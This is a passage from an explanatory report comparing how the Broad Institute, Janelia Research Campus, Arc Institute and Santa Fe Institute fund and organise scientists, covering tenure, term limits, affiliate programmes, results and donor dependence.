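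Donors' conditions also constrain the institute. Broad reported an operating surplus of $22.5 million for the year, but that figure includes gifts and pledges reserved for particular purposes or later years. Without them, it had an operating deficit of $69.2 million.

The professors were much better protected from funding cuts than the staff. Golub described Broad as "soft-funded", meaning that it hires when funding rises and shrinks when funding falls. A professor who loses a grant still has a university or hospital post, while a platform engineer has no job outside Broad.

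The pressure continued in 2026, when President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed 41 billion dollars for the NIH, 13 percent less than in 2026, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) notes that Congress had largely rejected or softened the previous year's proposals. The cut may therefore not happen, but even a cut that Congress later rejects makes planning harder. In 2025 Golub was already telling research groups to make sure they had enough money for a reasonable period before hiring anyone.

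### The effect on smaller laboratories

Some Harvard professors objected to Broad from the beginning. Thomas Maniatis, a prominent geneticist, complained that administrators had told the faculty about the institute only two weeks before the public announcement, at a meeting with no explanatory documents. Others worried that it would attract donations that would otherwise have gone to laboratories in ordinary departments. Scientists also disagreed about whether collecting huge amounts of data would teach biologists more than targeted experiments on a single problem. Maniatis thought both approaches were valid and expected the institute to turn out well.

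Schreiber replied that departments could do more through their affiliated professors, and that students could work on interdisciplinary projects in new laboratories. The growth in associate members supports him, since hundreds of professors have evidently found the connection worth having. But these benefits don't extend to a laboratory with no connection to Broad, particularly one at another university that competes with Broad for NIH grants.

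The Broads had no earlier ties to Harvard, MIT or even the East Coast, so their money probably didn't come at a department's expense. The 200 million dollars that the two universities promised to raise is more likely to have done so, because they would have been asking some of the same donors to give to their departments. The institute also paid out 93.6 million dollars in grants and other assistance in the year to June 2025, nearly 12 percent of its spending, and other institutions receive part of its federal grants.

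Credit is harder to divide. The 2005 HapMap paper appeared under the name of the whole consortium, and a hiring committee cannot easily tell from such a paper what a junior member did. That matters a great deal to an assistant professor approaching a tenure review, but less to a staff scientist, whose employer has seen the work firsthand.

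## Janelia: a funder's own campus with small groups and no tenure

The Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Ashburn, Virginia, does not offer tenure. Its scientists therefore don't have to satisfy a tenure committee, unlike an assistant professor who joins a large collaboration. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit that funds biomedical research, owns the campus, employs the scientists and pays for all their research. Of the six institutes, Janelia depends least on universities.

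HHMI depends heavily on universities. Its largest programme supports about 300 scientists, called investigators, who mostly run their laboratories at universities. When Janelia opened in 2006, HHMI was spending $470 million a year on investigators and $80 million on the campus, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*. In 2019 Janelia's share of HHMI's operating budget was just under 15 percent, according to *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, the fullest account of how the institute has worked out. Gerald Rubin, a geneticist and Janelia's first director, and Erin O'Shea, HHMI's president, published that essay in *eLife*, a journal that HHMI helped to found, so it is an inside view, though a fairly frank one.

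### A campus instead of 60 more investigators

According to Janelia, Rubin began discussing new ways to fund science in 1999 with Thomas Cech, a Nobel laureate about to become HHMI's president. By 2001 they had a specific alternative to a new campus, which was to raise the number of investigators from 300 to 360. An investigator cost HHMI roughly $1.6 million a year in 2006, so Janelia's budget, excluding the campus's $500 million construction cost, would have paid for about 50 more.

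HHMI's leaders thought universities handled most biomedical problems well, but not all. A new kind of microscope, for example, may need physicists, chemists, programmers and biologists, who belong to separate departments, and building it may take longer than the three to five years that most federal grants last. In 2004 Rubin asked more than 200 scientists to name an important problem that 100 people would have at least a 20 percent chance of solving in ten years. He also proposed what he called a deletion test, which HHMI described when it began recruiting. Under this test, Janelia should leave a question alone if somebody else would answer it in about the same time without Janelia.

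The scientists settled on two subjects, neural circuits and new imaging methods, a year after construction began. HHMI had already decided how people would work at Janelia.

### What the planners took from Bell Labs and Cambridge

The planners mainly studied Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Scientists at Bell Labs developed the transistor and the laser. The Cambridge laboratory never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, yet its discoveries between 1950 and 1980 earned Nobel Prizes on eight occasions, according to Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*. Rubin thought the two laboratories shared several practices.

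Both kept research groups small. Janelia limited groups to six people because Rubin believed that a person can have meaningful contact with only about 20 others. In a group of 20, all of that contact would be within the group, leaving none for the group next door.

The leaders of those groups also did experiments themselves. HHMI had surveyed its own investigators and found that most no longer had time to do so. At Bell Labs and Cambridge, senior scientists worked alongside junior ones, which Rubin told Harvard Magazine produced excellent communication and mentoring. The limit on group size also helps, since a leader managing 20 people is unlikely to spend much time at the bench.

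At each place, a single sponsor paid for everything and did not allow outside grants. Rubin argued that the rules and deadlines attached to grants get in the way of work across disciplines, and that some problems in biology might take 15 or 20 years. Both laboratories also judged their own people, without relying on outside experts. This suits collaborative work, which outside committees find hard to credit.

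Good support staff make small groups practical. A group of six cannot include a specialist in everything, so staff in Janelia's shared facilities design instruments, write software, breed genetically altered animals and run electron microscopes for all the groups.

The last principle was limited tenure, and Janelia went further by offering none. Rubin wanted high turnover. In Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004), he said people might stay for 10 or 15 years but not 30, because he wanted them while they were working scientists and expected many to move on to teaching or administration. The planners found another argument for turnover at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, where nearly all group leaders leave after nine years, however good they are. People there believed this made groups less competitive and more willing to cooperate.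 Two American institutes, Carnegie's embryology department and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had also done well without tenure, although both got much of their money from outside grants.

These reasons are plausible, but the planners' method was weak. They looked for what two extraordinary laboratories had in common, but many mediocre laboratories may also have had small groups and a single sponsor. Bell Labs and Cambridge also had the advantage of working on solid-state physics and molecular biology when those subjects were young and there was a lot to find. In *Janelia Farm*, Rubin (2006) did not treat the matter as settled and called the campus an experiment in the social engineering of research communities.

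### From first contract to transfer ticket

Under Janelia's original plan, group leaders signed on for six years and did not have to publish during that time. Janelia would then either offer them five more years or ask them to leave over the next two years, with HHMI research money to take along. Fellows, who were more junior, had five-year appointments and could supervise up to two people, according to The Scientist's *Janelia Farm staffing up*. The campus opened with ten group leaders and six fellows.

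By 2019 the first term for new group leaders had changed to five years. Someone starting an independent career received money for two laboratory members, a tiny group by the standards of university biology. Rubin and O'Shea believe such a group is equivalent to about five people elsewhere, because its leader writes no grant applications and can use the shared facilities. They do not explain how they got that figure.

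Janelia reviews each group leader at five years. A leader who passes gets five more years and a larger group (four paid scientists, according to Janelia's more recent recruitment page). At the end of the second term, the leader can compete for what Rubin and O'Shea call a "transfer ticket". The winners become HHMI investigators at a university or another research institution, where HHMI continues to support their work. The others get two years of transitional funding, worth about $1.5 million in 2019.

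Senior group leaders, who were to make up about a third of the total, had seven-year terms that Janelia could renew once. They helped recruit and mentor younger colleagues. They could also compete for the ticket, and those who did not get it received about three years of their budget.

HHMI's policy for investigators calls the test for a ticket a transition review. HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options* does not count passing it as an investigator review. Former Janelia leaders therefore still need two successful investigator reviews, like any other investigator, before they can ask for the longest wind-down of funding, which lasts up to five years.

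Janelia reported that two of its group leaders left for universities in 2022. Gwyneth Card, who had been at Janelia since 2010, went to Columbia University, and Tzumin Lee, who had arrived in 2009, went to the University of Michigan. Both had stayed past the ten-year limit, so it was evidently somewhat flexible.

The ticket makes a departing scientist very attractive to a university, which gains a professor whose research HHMI pays for. It also lets Janelia drop a subject without dismissing the person as a failure. But Janelia can offer the ticket only because its owner also runs a much larger programme at universities. An institute without such an owner would have to persuade another funder to provide the money, or set aside a good deal of its own.

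### What still connects Janelia to universities

Janelia does not award degrees. In the 13 years to 2019, only 23 students earned doctorates from the University of Cambridge, the University of Chicago or Johns Hopkins University for research they did on the campus, and only 12 other graduate or medical students visited for a year or more. In 2019 Janelia's 41 laboratories had 190 people, of whom half were postdocs, 40 percent were scientific staff and only a tenth were doctoral students.

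Most of the other links come from people joining and leaving. Many group leaders gave up university tenure to join. Nearly all will eventually leave, and Cech hoped that those who returned to universities would act as ambassadors for Janelia's technology. Janelia's planners wanted the campus to be some distance from ordinary academic life to keep out its habits, but they also built a guest house and ran conferences and visitor programmes to keep the scientists from becoming isolated.

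Janelia's directors have also moved between universities and the institute. Ron Vale, a cell biologist and HHMI investigator since 1995, succeeded Rubin in 2020. Nelson Spruston, who spent 16 years at Northwestern University before joining Janelia in 2011, took over in August 2024. Janelia (2024) announced that Vale would stay temporarily as a senior group leader and then return to an investigator's post.

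### What did not work

Small groups turned out to be good at inventing tools but not at producing them in quantity. A group of five can show that a new sensor works in one experiment, but it can't easily test hundreds of versions, choose the most reliable and supply it to other laboratories. Janelia therefore created project teams in 2008, in which professional staff turn a small laboratory's invention into a product that others can use. A project scientist runs each team, with advice from group leaders and senior managers. According to Janelia, five large projects at one point had about 60 staff between them.

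Staff scientists are therefore central at Janelia, as they are at Broad. In 2019, three-quarters of Janelia's researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders.

Recruitment was also difficult. Janelia found that it generally could not change how people liked to work once they had arrived, so it had to explain its expectations beforehand and hire only people who wanted to work that way. People who could lead a group straight after their doctorate made up a fifth of the group leaders it had recruited by 2019, but they rarely put themselves forward, so Janelia had to look for them.

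The most serious problem was a slow drift back towards ordinary academic habits. Unless managers pushed against it, people concentrated on keeping successful programmes going and building their individual records, and they took fewer risks. Rubin and O'Shea's explanation was that nearly everyone at Janelia will need another job, and the universities that might hire them look at whose name comes first or last on a paper. So although Janelia has no tenure, its scientists still have to consider what tenure committees elsewhere would think of them.

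Janelia responded by putting a time limit on research areas too. It planned to run three new areas at once, each for 15 years, and to replace one every five years. It would choose most of them through open competitions. FEMS's *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus, USA*, an advertisement for the head of one area, offered about $250 million over the 15 years, enough to support up to 15 group leaders.

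### What began at Janelia and what came with its recruits

Janelia's best-known tool is probably GCaMP, a family of proteins that glow more brightly when they bind calcium. The calcium level inside a neuron rises sharply when it fires, so researchers can engineer an animal's neurons to make GCaMP and watch them fire under a microscope. By 2019 other scientists had cited Janelia's three main GCaMP papers more than 3,600 times, and a repository had sent out over 4,800 copies of the DNA needed to make the protein.

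Researchers in Japan published the first version of GCaMP in 2001, five years before Janelia's campus opened. Janelia's scientists made it much better, and a project team devoted largely to protein engineering and mass testing continued the work. This is a good example of what the institute is for, since a university postdoc who spent years making small improvements to someone else's protein would have trouble finding a job.

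The 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry is weaker evidence. Eric Betzig, a Janelia group leader, shared it for a way to distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, which ordinary light microscopes blur together. His method makes only a few fluorescent molecules glow at a time, far enough apart for a computer to find the centre of each. After thousands of rounds, the computer combines the positions into a single sharp image.

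Janelia's *Our Model* quotes Betzig as saying that he had pitched the idea ten years before he and Harald Hess made it work. They built their first microscope in Hess's living room in California before the campus opened, when neither had a university post. Janelia then hired both of them. The prize shows that Janelia was willing to take a risk on people whom a university might have overlooked, but the central discovery owes little to Janelia's working conditions. The later microscopes are better evidence of what those conditions contributed. By 2019 companies were selling, or preparing to sell, four new designs from Janelia, and the institute had granted more than 270 licences for research or for open-source hardware.

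The fruit fly wiring map has the strongest claim to have started on the campus. In March 2009, eight Janelia laboratories and two visiting scientists began a project to map the fly's brain neuron by neuron, with $1.8 million for the first 18 months, according to HHMI's *What's in a Brain?*. The researchers had to cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and trace each neuron from one image to the next. Davi Bock, who led the imaging of a whole fly brain there, said the work needed more than 20 people and called it "an only-at-Janelia kind of project", as Technology Networks' *Unlocking the Secrets of Brain Organization* reported.

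In 2024 a consortium led from Princeton University completed a map of all 54.5 million connections in a fly's brain, using images that Bock's group had made at Janelia. The credit therefore belongs to more than one institution, although Michigan Public's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) presents the map as Janelia's most famous work. A team has since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, as Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes. The whole effort took about 15 years, several times the length of a typical federal grant.

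Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia passes its own deletion test. They also say that the importance of its tools won't be clear for another decade, and that even then it will be difficult to compare its work with that of university laboratories. Economists have compared HHMI's investigators with similar scientists on ordinary grants, but Rubin and O'Shea offer no such comparison for Janelia's group leaders. It is therefore hard to say whether HHMI got more from the campus than it would have from funding 60 more investigators.

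### The change of direction in 2026

Janelia's first 15-year programme, on how the brain produces thought, began in 2019. The second, on the physiology of cells, followed in 2022. In June 2026 Janelia decided to close both.

The money will go towards *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult and has no top to its skull, so scientists can watch all of its roughly 650,000 neurons while it behaves. Zebrafish, the usual choice, are transparent only as larvae, when they have about 80,000. Janelia expects to go from about 10 scientists working on *Danionella* to 100 or more. They will also build an AI system to help propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the data. Janelia says HHMI plans to invest $500 million in AI for science over ten years.

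Six to eight laboratories that study rodents have to close. McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that the laboratories' leaders have about three years to finish their projects and find new jobs, and that each will receive an extra $1 million. Janelia offered some other groups the chance to switch to the new subject.

Two of the scientists who have to leave told McMurray they felt betrayed. One, a group leader in the brain programme, said Janelia had broken all its promises of long-term stability. Four or five years had been enough to set up ambitious experiments but not to turn them into papers. That leader now has to compete for university jobs with few publications and no grant record, because Janelia doesn't allow its scientists to apply for grants.

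Rubin replied that both programmes had first-rate people but that their research could have happened elsewhere. He argued that because HHMI has very large resources, it has a responsibility to do things that others are not doing. Spruston acknowledged that the decision was hard on those leaving and pointed to the three years' notice and the money.

Rubin's argument reasonably defends the choice of subject, which outside neuroscientists such as Kenneth Miller of Columbia University praised as bold. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington, however, questioned putting so much into a niche topic of uncertain value when other funding is scarce. Neither Rubin nor Spruston really answered the complaint about trust. Although Janelia had promised 15 years only to the research area, and five years with a chance of renewal to each person, a scientist deciding whether to accept the five would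 still have taken the 15 into account, since renewal is worth little if the whole programme closes.

A more general worry is that posts without tenure put good people off. Rubin and O'Shea reasonably replied in 2019 that tenure had proved unnecessary for recruiting excellent scientists and that many of their recruits had given it up to come. One recruit in 2011 said he felt that if he did not get back to the laboratory then, he never would, according to HHMI. However, this evidence covers only the people who came, not those who never applied, and it dates from before Janelia closed two programmes early.

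The next recruits will have to judge how long the new programme may last. O'Shea told Michigan Public that she would be ecstatic if, in ten years, scientists understood just one complex behaviour in the fish, such as schooling. The new programme replaces two that Janelia decided to close before either had run for ten years.

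## Arc Institute: eight-year funding for professors at three universities

A Janelia group leader whose programme closes has to find another job. Leading scientists at the Arc Institute, a biomedical research nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, serve limited terms too, but they are usually also professors at a nearby university.

Silvana Konermann, Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison founded Arc Institute in December 2021. According to Arc, donors promised more than $650 million, and three universities joined as partners: Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Konermann was an assistant professor of biochemistry at Stanford, and Hsu taught bioengineering at Berkeley. Collison, who is married to Konermann, co-founded the payments company Stripe. The three founders wanted to study complex diseases, such as cancer and Alzheimer's,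 which have no single genetic or infectious cause.

Konermann and Hsu met in the 2010s at Broad, where both worked for the gene-editing pioneer Feng Zhang, and HHMI later gave Konermann a fellowship. Arc shares professors with universities and employs many professional scientists, as Broad does, and it pays for its leading scientists' research with private money, as HHMI does.

### What the founders thought was wrong with grants

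Hsu complained about NIH grants in Freethink's *How Arc Institute is bringing science into the century of biology*. The standard grant, the R01, provides $250,000 a year, from which a professor has to pay for salaries, equipment, supplies and animals. The money takes about a year to arrive even if the first application succeeds. Scientists win their first R01 at a median age of 42. Hsu also said that the NIH rejects 90 percent of applications, but that figure may be too high, since *Rethinking Funding for Scientific Innovation* (Bauer, 2022) gives a success rate of 20 percent.

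Konermann was more concerned about which projects get the money. The NIH spends taxpayers' money and may have to explain a failed project to Congress, so it prefers safer projects. She considers this rational for the NIH, but thinks those projects may not be the most innovative or important. She and Hsu wanted science to have more than one system of incentives, and didn't propose to replace the NIH.

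A grant also commits a scientist to a project, even one that has stopped working. Before Arc, the three founders had worked on Fast Grants, a programme that gave out about $50 million for Covid research. Applications took 30 minutes and the money arrived within two weeks. When the programme asked recipients how their research would change if they could spend all their existing funding freely, 78 percent said "a lot". The founders decided to fund people instead of projects. In their launch essay, they argued that paying scientists in advance would also reduce the influence of individual credit and prestigious journals on them.

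The survey shows that many scientists feel constrained, but not that they would do better work without the constraints. The respondents had sought emergency money in a pandemic, so they may not be typical.

### Two tiers and the steps between them

Arc calls its core researchers Core Investigators and its affiliates Innovation Investigators. It also has two smaller programmes, one for scientists who have just finished their doctorates and another that makes one-time payments to faculty at the partner universities.

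| Post | Term | What Arc pays | Where the laboratory is | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Investigator | Eight years, renewable | Salary and a full budget for up to 18 people | Arc | 9 |
| Science Fellow | Five years | Salary and a budget for a group of about two to four | Arc | 3 |
| Innovation Investigator | Five years, renewable | $1 million, at $200,000 a year | University, apart from two at Arc | 17 |
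| Ignite Award | One payment | $100,000 | University | 15 in 2025 |

Arc employs the core researchers and guarantees their budgets for every year of the term, according to Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*. These researchers choose their own subjects and do not have to write grant applications. Their groups can be three times as large as Janelia originally allowed. Janelia's planners feared that people in big groups would talk only to each other, whereas Arc relies on putting everyone in one building to get groups talking to one another.

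Arc can't appoint university professors. When applications opened in 2022, *Building Arc's scientific community* explained that university posts for new core researchers were at the universities' discretion. Professors already at one of the three universities can apply to Arc directly. Arc recruits people from elsewhere through joint searches with individual departments. In its search with Stanford's bioengineering department, for example, candidates must apply separately to both institutions. Arc would employ the successful candidate and pay for the laboratory, while Stanford would provide a tenure-line post as an associate or full professor.

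Each side can therefore reject the other's preferred candidate. That probably slows recruitment, but a department doesn't have to accept a colleague whom a private institute chose. Two of the three core researchers Arc appointed in 2024 came through joint searches with Stanford's pathology and genetics departments.

The main benefit of the professorship is access to students. Arc doesn't enrol its own, but doctoral students at the three universities can do their research in its laboratories. A tenured university post should also make the end of an Arc term less frightening, though how much less depends on whether the university would take over a salary Arc had been paying. When a term ends, Arc plans to ask for the most striking effect of the scientist's work. Konermann said in 2022 that this could be a breakthrough or a technology and did not have to be a paper.

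Affiliates get much less. They keep their jobs and laboratories at the university, and Arc Institute gives them $200,000 a year in direct costs, so the university's overhead does not come out of it. This is less than one R01, and most laboratories need more than that, so affiliates still have to apply for grants. But they can spend Arc's money on ideas that a grant committee would reject. They can also use Arc's equipment and some of its laboratory space, and attend its seminars and annual retreat.

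The smaller awards let Arc get to know people before it commits more money to them. Three of the seven affiliates it appointed in 2025 had already won Ignite Awards. Science Fellows each run a small group straight after their doctorate. A core researcher mentors them, and they receive training in management and in grant writing, which most of them will presumably need after five years.

### One professor through both routes

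Isha Jain studies how the body responds to oxygen and vitamins, and whether changing the supply of either could treat disease. She was an assistant professor at UCSF, with a post at the Gladstone Institutes, an independent research organisation in San Francisco. In 2023 she joined Arc's first group of affiliates. Her laboratory stayed where it was, according to UCSF (2023), and Arc added $1 million over five years to her other funding.

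A year later Arc made her a core researcher, with an eight-year term and a full budget. She kept her posts at UCSF and Gladstone, and her group now works partly in Arc's building and partly at Gladstone. Arc Institute's *Welcome to the Jain lab!* lists 16 people including her, close to Arc's limit of 18. Four are graduate students, all with outside fellowships from sources such as the NSF and the NIH. Several of the postdocs also have outside fellowships.

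This is an important difference from Janelia, where a departing group leader complained of having no grant record. Arc's core researchers can also keep federal grants they already have, according to Grantable's *Arc Core Investigator Program*. They don't need to seek grants, but they and their students can build a grant record that another employer would recognise.

Hani Goodarzi, who uses AI to study how cancer spreads, joined Arc directly as a core investigator. Gadye (2023) reported in *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF* that Goodarzi would move his laboratory to Palo Alto and keep his UCSF appointment. Arc paid him $273,663 in 2024, according to *Arc Research Institute*, ProPublica's summary of the institute's tax filings.

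UCSF keeps a professor in this arrangement, and its students can work in a well-funded laboratory. But the laboratory moves out of UCSF, and a professor who stops applying for grants no longer brings in overhead payments. Arc returns some money to its partners. According to Grantable, Arc's $11.26 million of grants in 2024 included $4 million to UCSF for an endowed chair and $3.79 million to Stanford for fellowships.

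### Technology Centers and the Virtual Cell Initiative

Arc has five shared technical groups, called Technology Centers, which cover genome engineering, the measurement of DNA, RNA and proteins, cell models, animal models, and computing. The founders thought universities rewarded new tools but gave people little reason to compare them, improve them or make them reliable. Skilled researchers also tended to leave for industry after a doctorate or postdoc. In *Technologies drive scientific progress*, Arc therefore promised permanent posts at industry salaries, with 10 to 20 scientists and a separate research budget for each centre.

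The centres were originally meant to develop tools with the core laboratories. They still do, but Arc Institute's *Arc Technology Centers* now describes them as the driving force behind two large shared projects. One is a search for the causes of Alzheimer's disease. The other, the Virtual Cell Initiative, aims to predict how a cell will respond to a drug or genetic change, so that researchers can search by computer for ways to make a diseased cell healthy.

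In the virtual cell project, staff in the genome engineering centre switch off genes in large numbers of cells, and other specialists measure which genes are active in each cell afterwards. A machine-learning team trains a model on the results, and the model's predictions help the team choose the next experiments. The core laboratories, several of which specialise in gene editing or machine learning, contribute expertise and can use the resulting data and methods in their own work.

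A university would find it difficult to staff this. In late 2026, Arc Institute advertised a base salary of $380,000 to $420,000, plus a bonus and regular cash retention payments, for someone to lead six machine-learning scientists and engineers. That is well above the $245,574 Arc paid Konermann, its executive director, in 2024. Arc can offer professors freedom from having to seek grants, but it has to compete with AI companies for machine-learning staff.

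Arc's staff counts for 2026 range from "more than 300" in that advertisement to over 400 on its main information page. Nine core laboratories with 18 people each would have 162, so a large share of the staff, perhaps more than half, must work elsewhere in the institute. In 2023, Arc Institute's *Our progress, one year in* set out a five-year path to 15 core researchers. UCSF expected as many as 15 by 2025, but Arc had nine at the end of that year.

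Arc's founders promised to back scientists and let them follow their curiosity, but much of the institute now works on two goals that it chose itself. Hsu argues that some problems are too large for an R01 grant and too far from a product for venture capital, so an institute has to organise the work. That is a good reason to have the projects, but not all of Arc's results can then count as evidence for giving scientists unrestricted money.

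### Results so far

The Evo models are Arc's best-known work. They resemble the language models behind chatbots but are trained on DNA sequences. A model trained on enough genomes can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful ones, and can also generate new sequences. Arc released Evo 2, trained on the DNA of nearly 130,000 species, in February 2025, and *Nature* later published the paper on it. Arc Institute's *Meet Our Leadership Teams* credits the series to Hsu's laboratory. Brian Hie, one of the first affiliates, led the work with Hsu from Stanford. Hie had used language models to study proteins before joining, so in this case the cheaper affiliate tier gave Arc a collaborator with the right background.

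Hsu's laboratory also developed bridge recombinases, which it described in *Nature* in June 2024. CRISPR usually works by cutting DNA at a chosen place and leaving the cell to repair the cut. A bridge recombinase instead uses an RNA molecule that recognises two pieces of DNA at once, and the enzyme then joins them. Scientists can program both ends of the RNA to insert, remove or reverse a chosen stretch of DNA.

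The virtual cell project produced its first model, State, in June 2025. Arc Institute trained it on nearly 170 million unaltered cells and more than 100 million cells that researchers had treated with drugs or altered genetically. One part of the model summarizes a cell's gene activity as a short set of numbers. The other predicts how those numbers will shift across a group of cells after a treatment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). State can make predictions for types of cell for which it had no treatment data, and it did so better than earlier methods. These predictions could save a laboratory many experiments, but researchers would need to know much more than which genes a drug affects to tell whether it will help a patient.

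Arc also maintains a public atlas of cell measurements. Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025) announced the first version, and Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas* now lists more than 602 million. The company Tahoe Therapeutics produced 100 million of these by testing drugs on 50 cancer cell lines. The rest, which Lamin's *Simpler queries for the 2.5B transcriptional profiles* counts as more than 502 million cells from 27 organisms, come from existing datasets that Arc collected and processed consistently. The total therefore reflects Arc's work in curating data more than in producing it, though its role in production is growing. In January 2026, Biohub (2026) announced that it would join Arc and Tahoe in measuring at least 120 million more cells.

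Arc also runs an annual competition for virtual cell models, with a top prize of $100,000 in its first year. The 2026 contest attracted more than 5,000 registrants, according to Simplify's *Arc Institute*. Because Arc both builds models and chooses how to score them, its scoring may favour the abilities its own models have. Opening the contest to everyone partly addresses this problem, because outsiders can beat Arc's methods in public or point out flaws in the scoring.

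### What nobody can know yet

Arc opened its first laboratories in the summer of 2022, so its first eight-year terms will end in about 2030. No one has been through a renewal yet, so no one knows how Arc will treat a scientist who took a large risk and failed. How it treats such scientists will test the founders' promise better than any successful paper. Bauer, a student fellow at Harvard Law School when Arc was recruiting its first scientists, called the model hopeful but thought only time would show whether it led to real breakthroughs.

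Many of Arc's recruits had already done well under the system its founders criticise. Jain had won an NIH award for starting an independent career early. Christoph Thaiss, who joined the core in 2024, had an NIH award for innovative research and several private awards. Such people would probably have produced good work anywhere. Arc's list of achievements includes a drug that mimics the effects of thin mountain air, which comes from a line of research Jain was already pursuing when Arc hired her. Evo is stronger evidence of the institute's value, because it needed a combination of biologists, machine-learning specialists and computing that an ordinary grant would not have paid for.

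The Science Fellows may eventually be a better test of Arc's judgement, because Arc chooses them before they have run a laboratory. There are only three so far, so it will take many years to learn much from them.

### A few donors and a promise to 2030

Donations made up 98.5 percent of Arc's income in 2024, and investments 1.4 percent. Income also varies a good deal from year to year. Arc received $53.6 million in 2023, when it spent $10.6 million more than it took in, and $122.3 million in 2024. At the end of 2024 its net assets would have covered about 15 months of spending, so a core researcher's eight-year guarantee depends on continued donations.

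Most of the founding donors made their money in technology, including Collison and his brother John, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A slump in that industry could affect several of them at once. Under the plan at the launch, Konermann, the executive director, had the final say on funding, although she also leads a laboratory that Arc funds and is married to Collison, a major donor. Collison was to have no part in running the institute. Arc has outside directors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but a board would need independent scientific advice to judge whether Konermann's laboratory deserved another eight years of funding.

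In Arc's defence, it has found new supporters since the launch, including several people from the trading firm Jane Street. The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, also chose Arc as a grantee in 2025, as Arc Institute announced. Public money is not necessarily safer either, as Broad's layoffs showed.

Arc spent about $186 million from 2021 to 2024. If it kept spending at the 2024 rate of $82.8 million a year and raised nothing beyond the original $650 million pledge, the money would run out around the middle of 2030, just as the first core researchers come up for renewal.

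## Santa Fe Institute: a small core and a large external faculty

The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico has more than 100 affiliates, whom it calls external faculty, and the universities that employ them pay their salaries. By comparison, Arc gives each of its affiliates $1 million over five years. Only about 12 professors and 17 postdocs work at the Santa Fe Institute itself, according to its advertisement for postdocs starting in 2026. They study complex systems, such as economies, cities and immune systems, in which many interacting parts produce patterns that are hard to predict from the parts alone.

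### Why scientists from Los Alamos wanted it

Most of the Santa Fe Institute's founders worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Dillon (2001), in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, traces the idea for the institute to George Cowan, a chemist there who also sat on President Reagan's White House Science Council. On the council, he saw eminent specialists struggle with broad problems of science and society. He understood why scientists specialised, since Nobel Prizes had generally gone to people who broke a problem into small parts. But he and his colleagues worried that discoveries would slow if everyone kept returning to the same narrow topics.

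By the early 1980s, computers could simulate nonlinear systems, whose equations are usually too hard to solve by hand. In such systems, a small change in one place can have a disproportionately large effect elsewhere. The Los Alamos group hoped that methods from physics would also work in biology and economics.

The founders argued for months about what to study. Nicholas Metropolis, a computing pioneer, proposed computer science. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics, wanted a synthesis as grand as plate tectonics or evolution. The founders then held two small conferences, where several speakers described how simple elements give rise to complex behaviour. They chose complexity as their subject and left the word vague so that it would cover many fields.

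The founders set up the institute in 1984 without departments. Researchers came for anything from a day to a few years, and only a handful stayed longer. Nobody has tenure. Resident professors serve renewable five-year terms, according to the Santa Fe Institute's 2025 advertisement. They have no formal teaching, but the institute expects them to help with funding proposals, postdocs, summer schools and outreach to companies. The institute does not grant degrees, according to SHARE New Mexico's *Santa Fe Institute*.

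### Too poor for laboratories

The founders also lacked the money for much more than a place for visitors. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) describes a much larger plan found in the institute's archives. In 1984 the founders hoped to raise $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorial chairs and $60 million to hire a hundred scientists. The first-year budget was about $100,000.

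Li Vigni, a researcher at France's CNRS, argues that this shortage helped turn complexity science into a subject studied almost entirely on computers. The founders had wanted experiments too. Gell-Mann contrasted their plan with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had no experimental work, and the founding documents allowed for laboratories. But the institute spent its early years in rented space, including a former convent, and its eventual permanent home was a mansion in a residential area.

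Neighbours objected to the institute's move because they expected more traffic and worried about who might buy the building if the institute ran out of money. In 1993 the city let the institute move in but banned laboratories. Bruce Abell, a vice president, assured officials that its researchers experimented only on whiteboards and computers. Computers were cheap compared with laboratories. In 2013 the institute replaced its computing cluster for $50,000, and in 2019 and 2020 it spent about 2 percent of its budget on technology.

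The archives show that the founders gave up something they had wanted, but money and neighbours probably explain less than Li Vigni suggests. The city's ban came nine years after the institute was founded, when most of its work was already computational. Even the $230 million plan set aside only $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms combined. Li Vigni also cites the founders' background in physics as a cause, and several of them had used computer simulations in nuclear research. With more money, they might have built a few laboratories beside a large group of theorists.

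### How the external faculty works

The institute appointed nine new external professors in 2022, eight in 2023, seven in 2024 and ten in 2025, according to its annual announcements, most recently *SFI welcomes new 2025 external professors* (2025). At that rate, a group of 100 could stay the same size only if members remained for about 12 years on average. Appointments were for three years in about 2010, according to the institute's *SFI board and faculty appointments*, so 12 years would be about four terms, and renewal must be common. Ricard Solé, for example, who directs a complexity laboratory in Barcelona, has been an external professor since 1997.

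Many candidates already know the institute well. Daniel Stein, a physicist who joined the external faculty in 2018, had worked on its first summer school in 1987 and later served on its Science Board, according to the institute's *New external faculty announced 2018* (2018). Allison Stanger, a political scientist who joined the same year, had begun collaborating with three of the institute's researchers during a short stay. The institute can therefore see how someone works with people from other fields before offering them a title, but it also risks choosing people who already agree with it.

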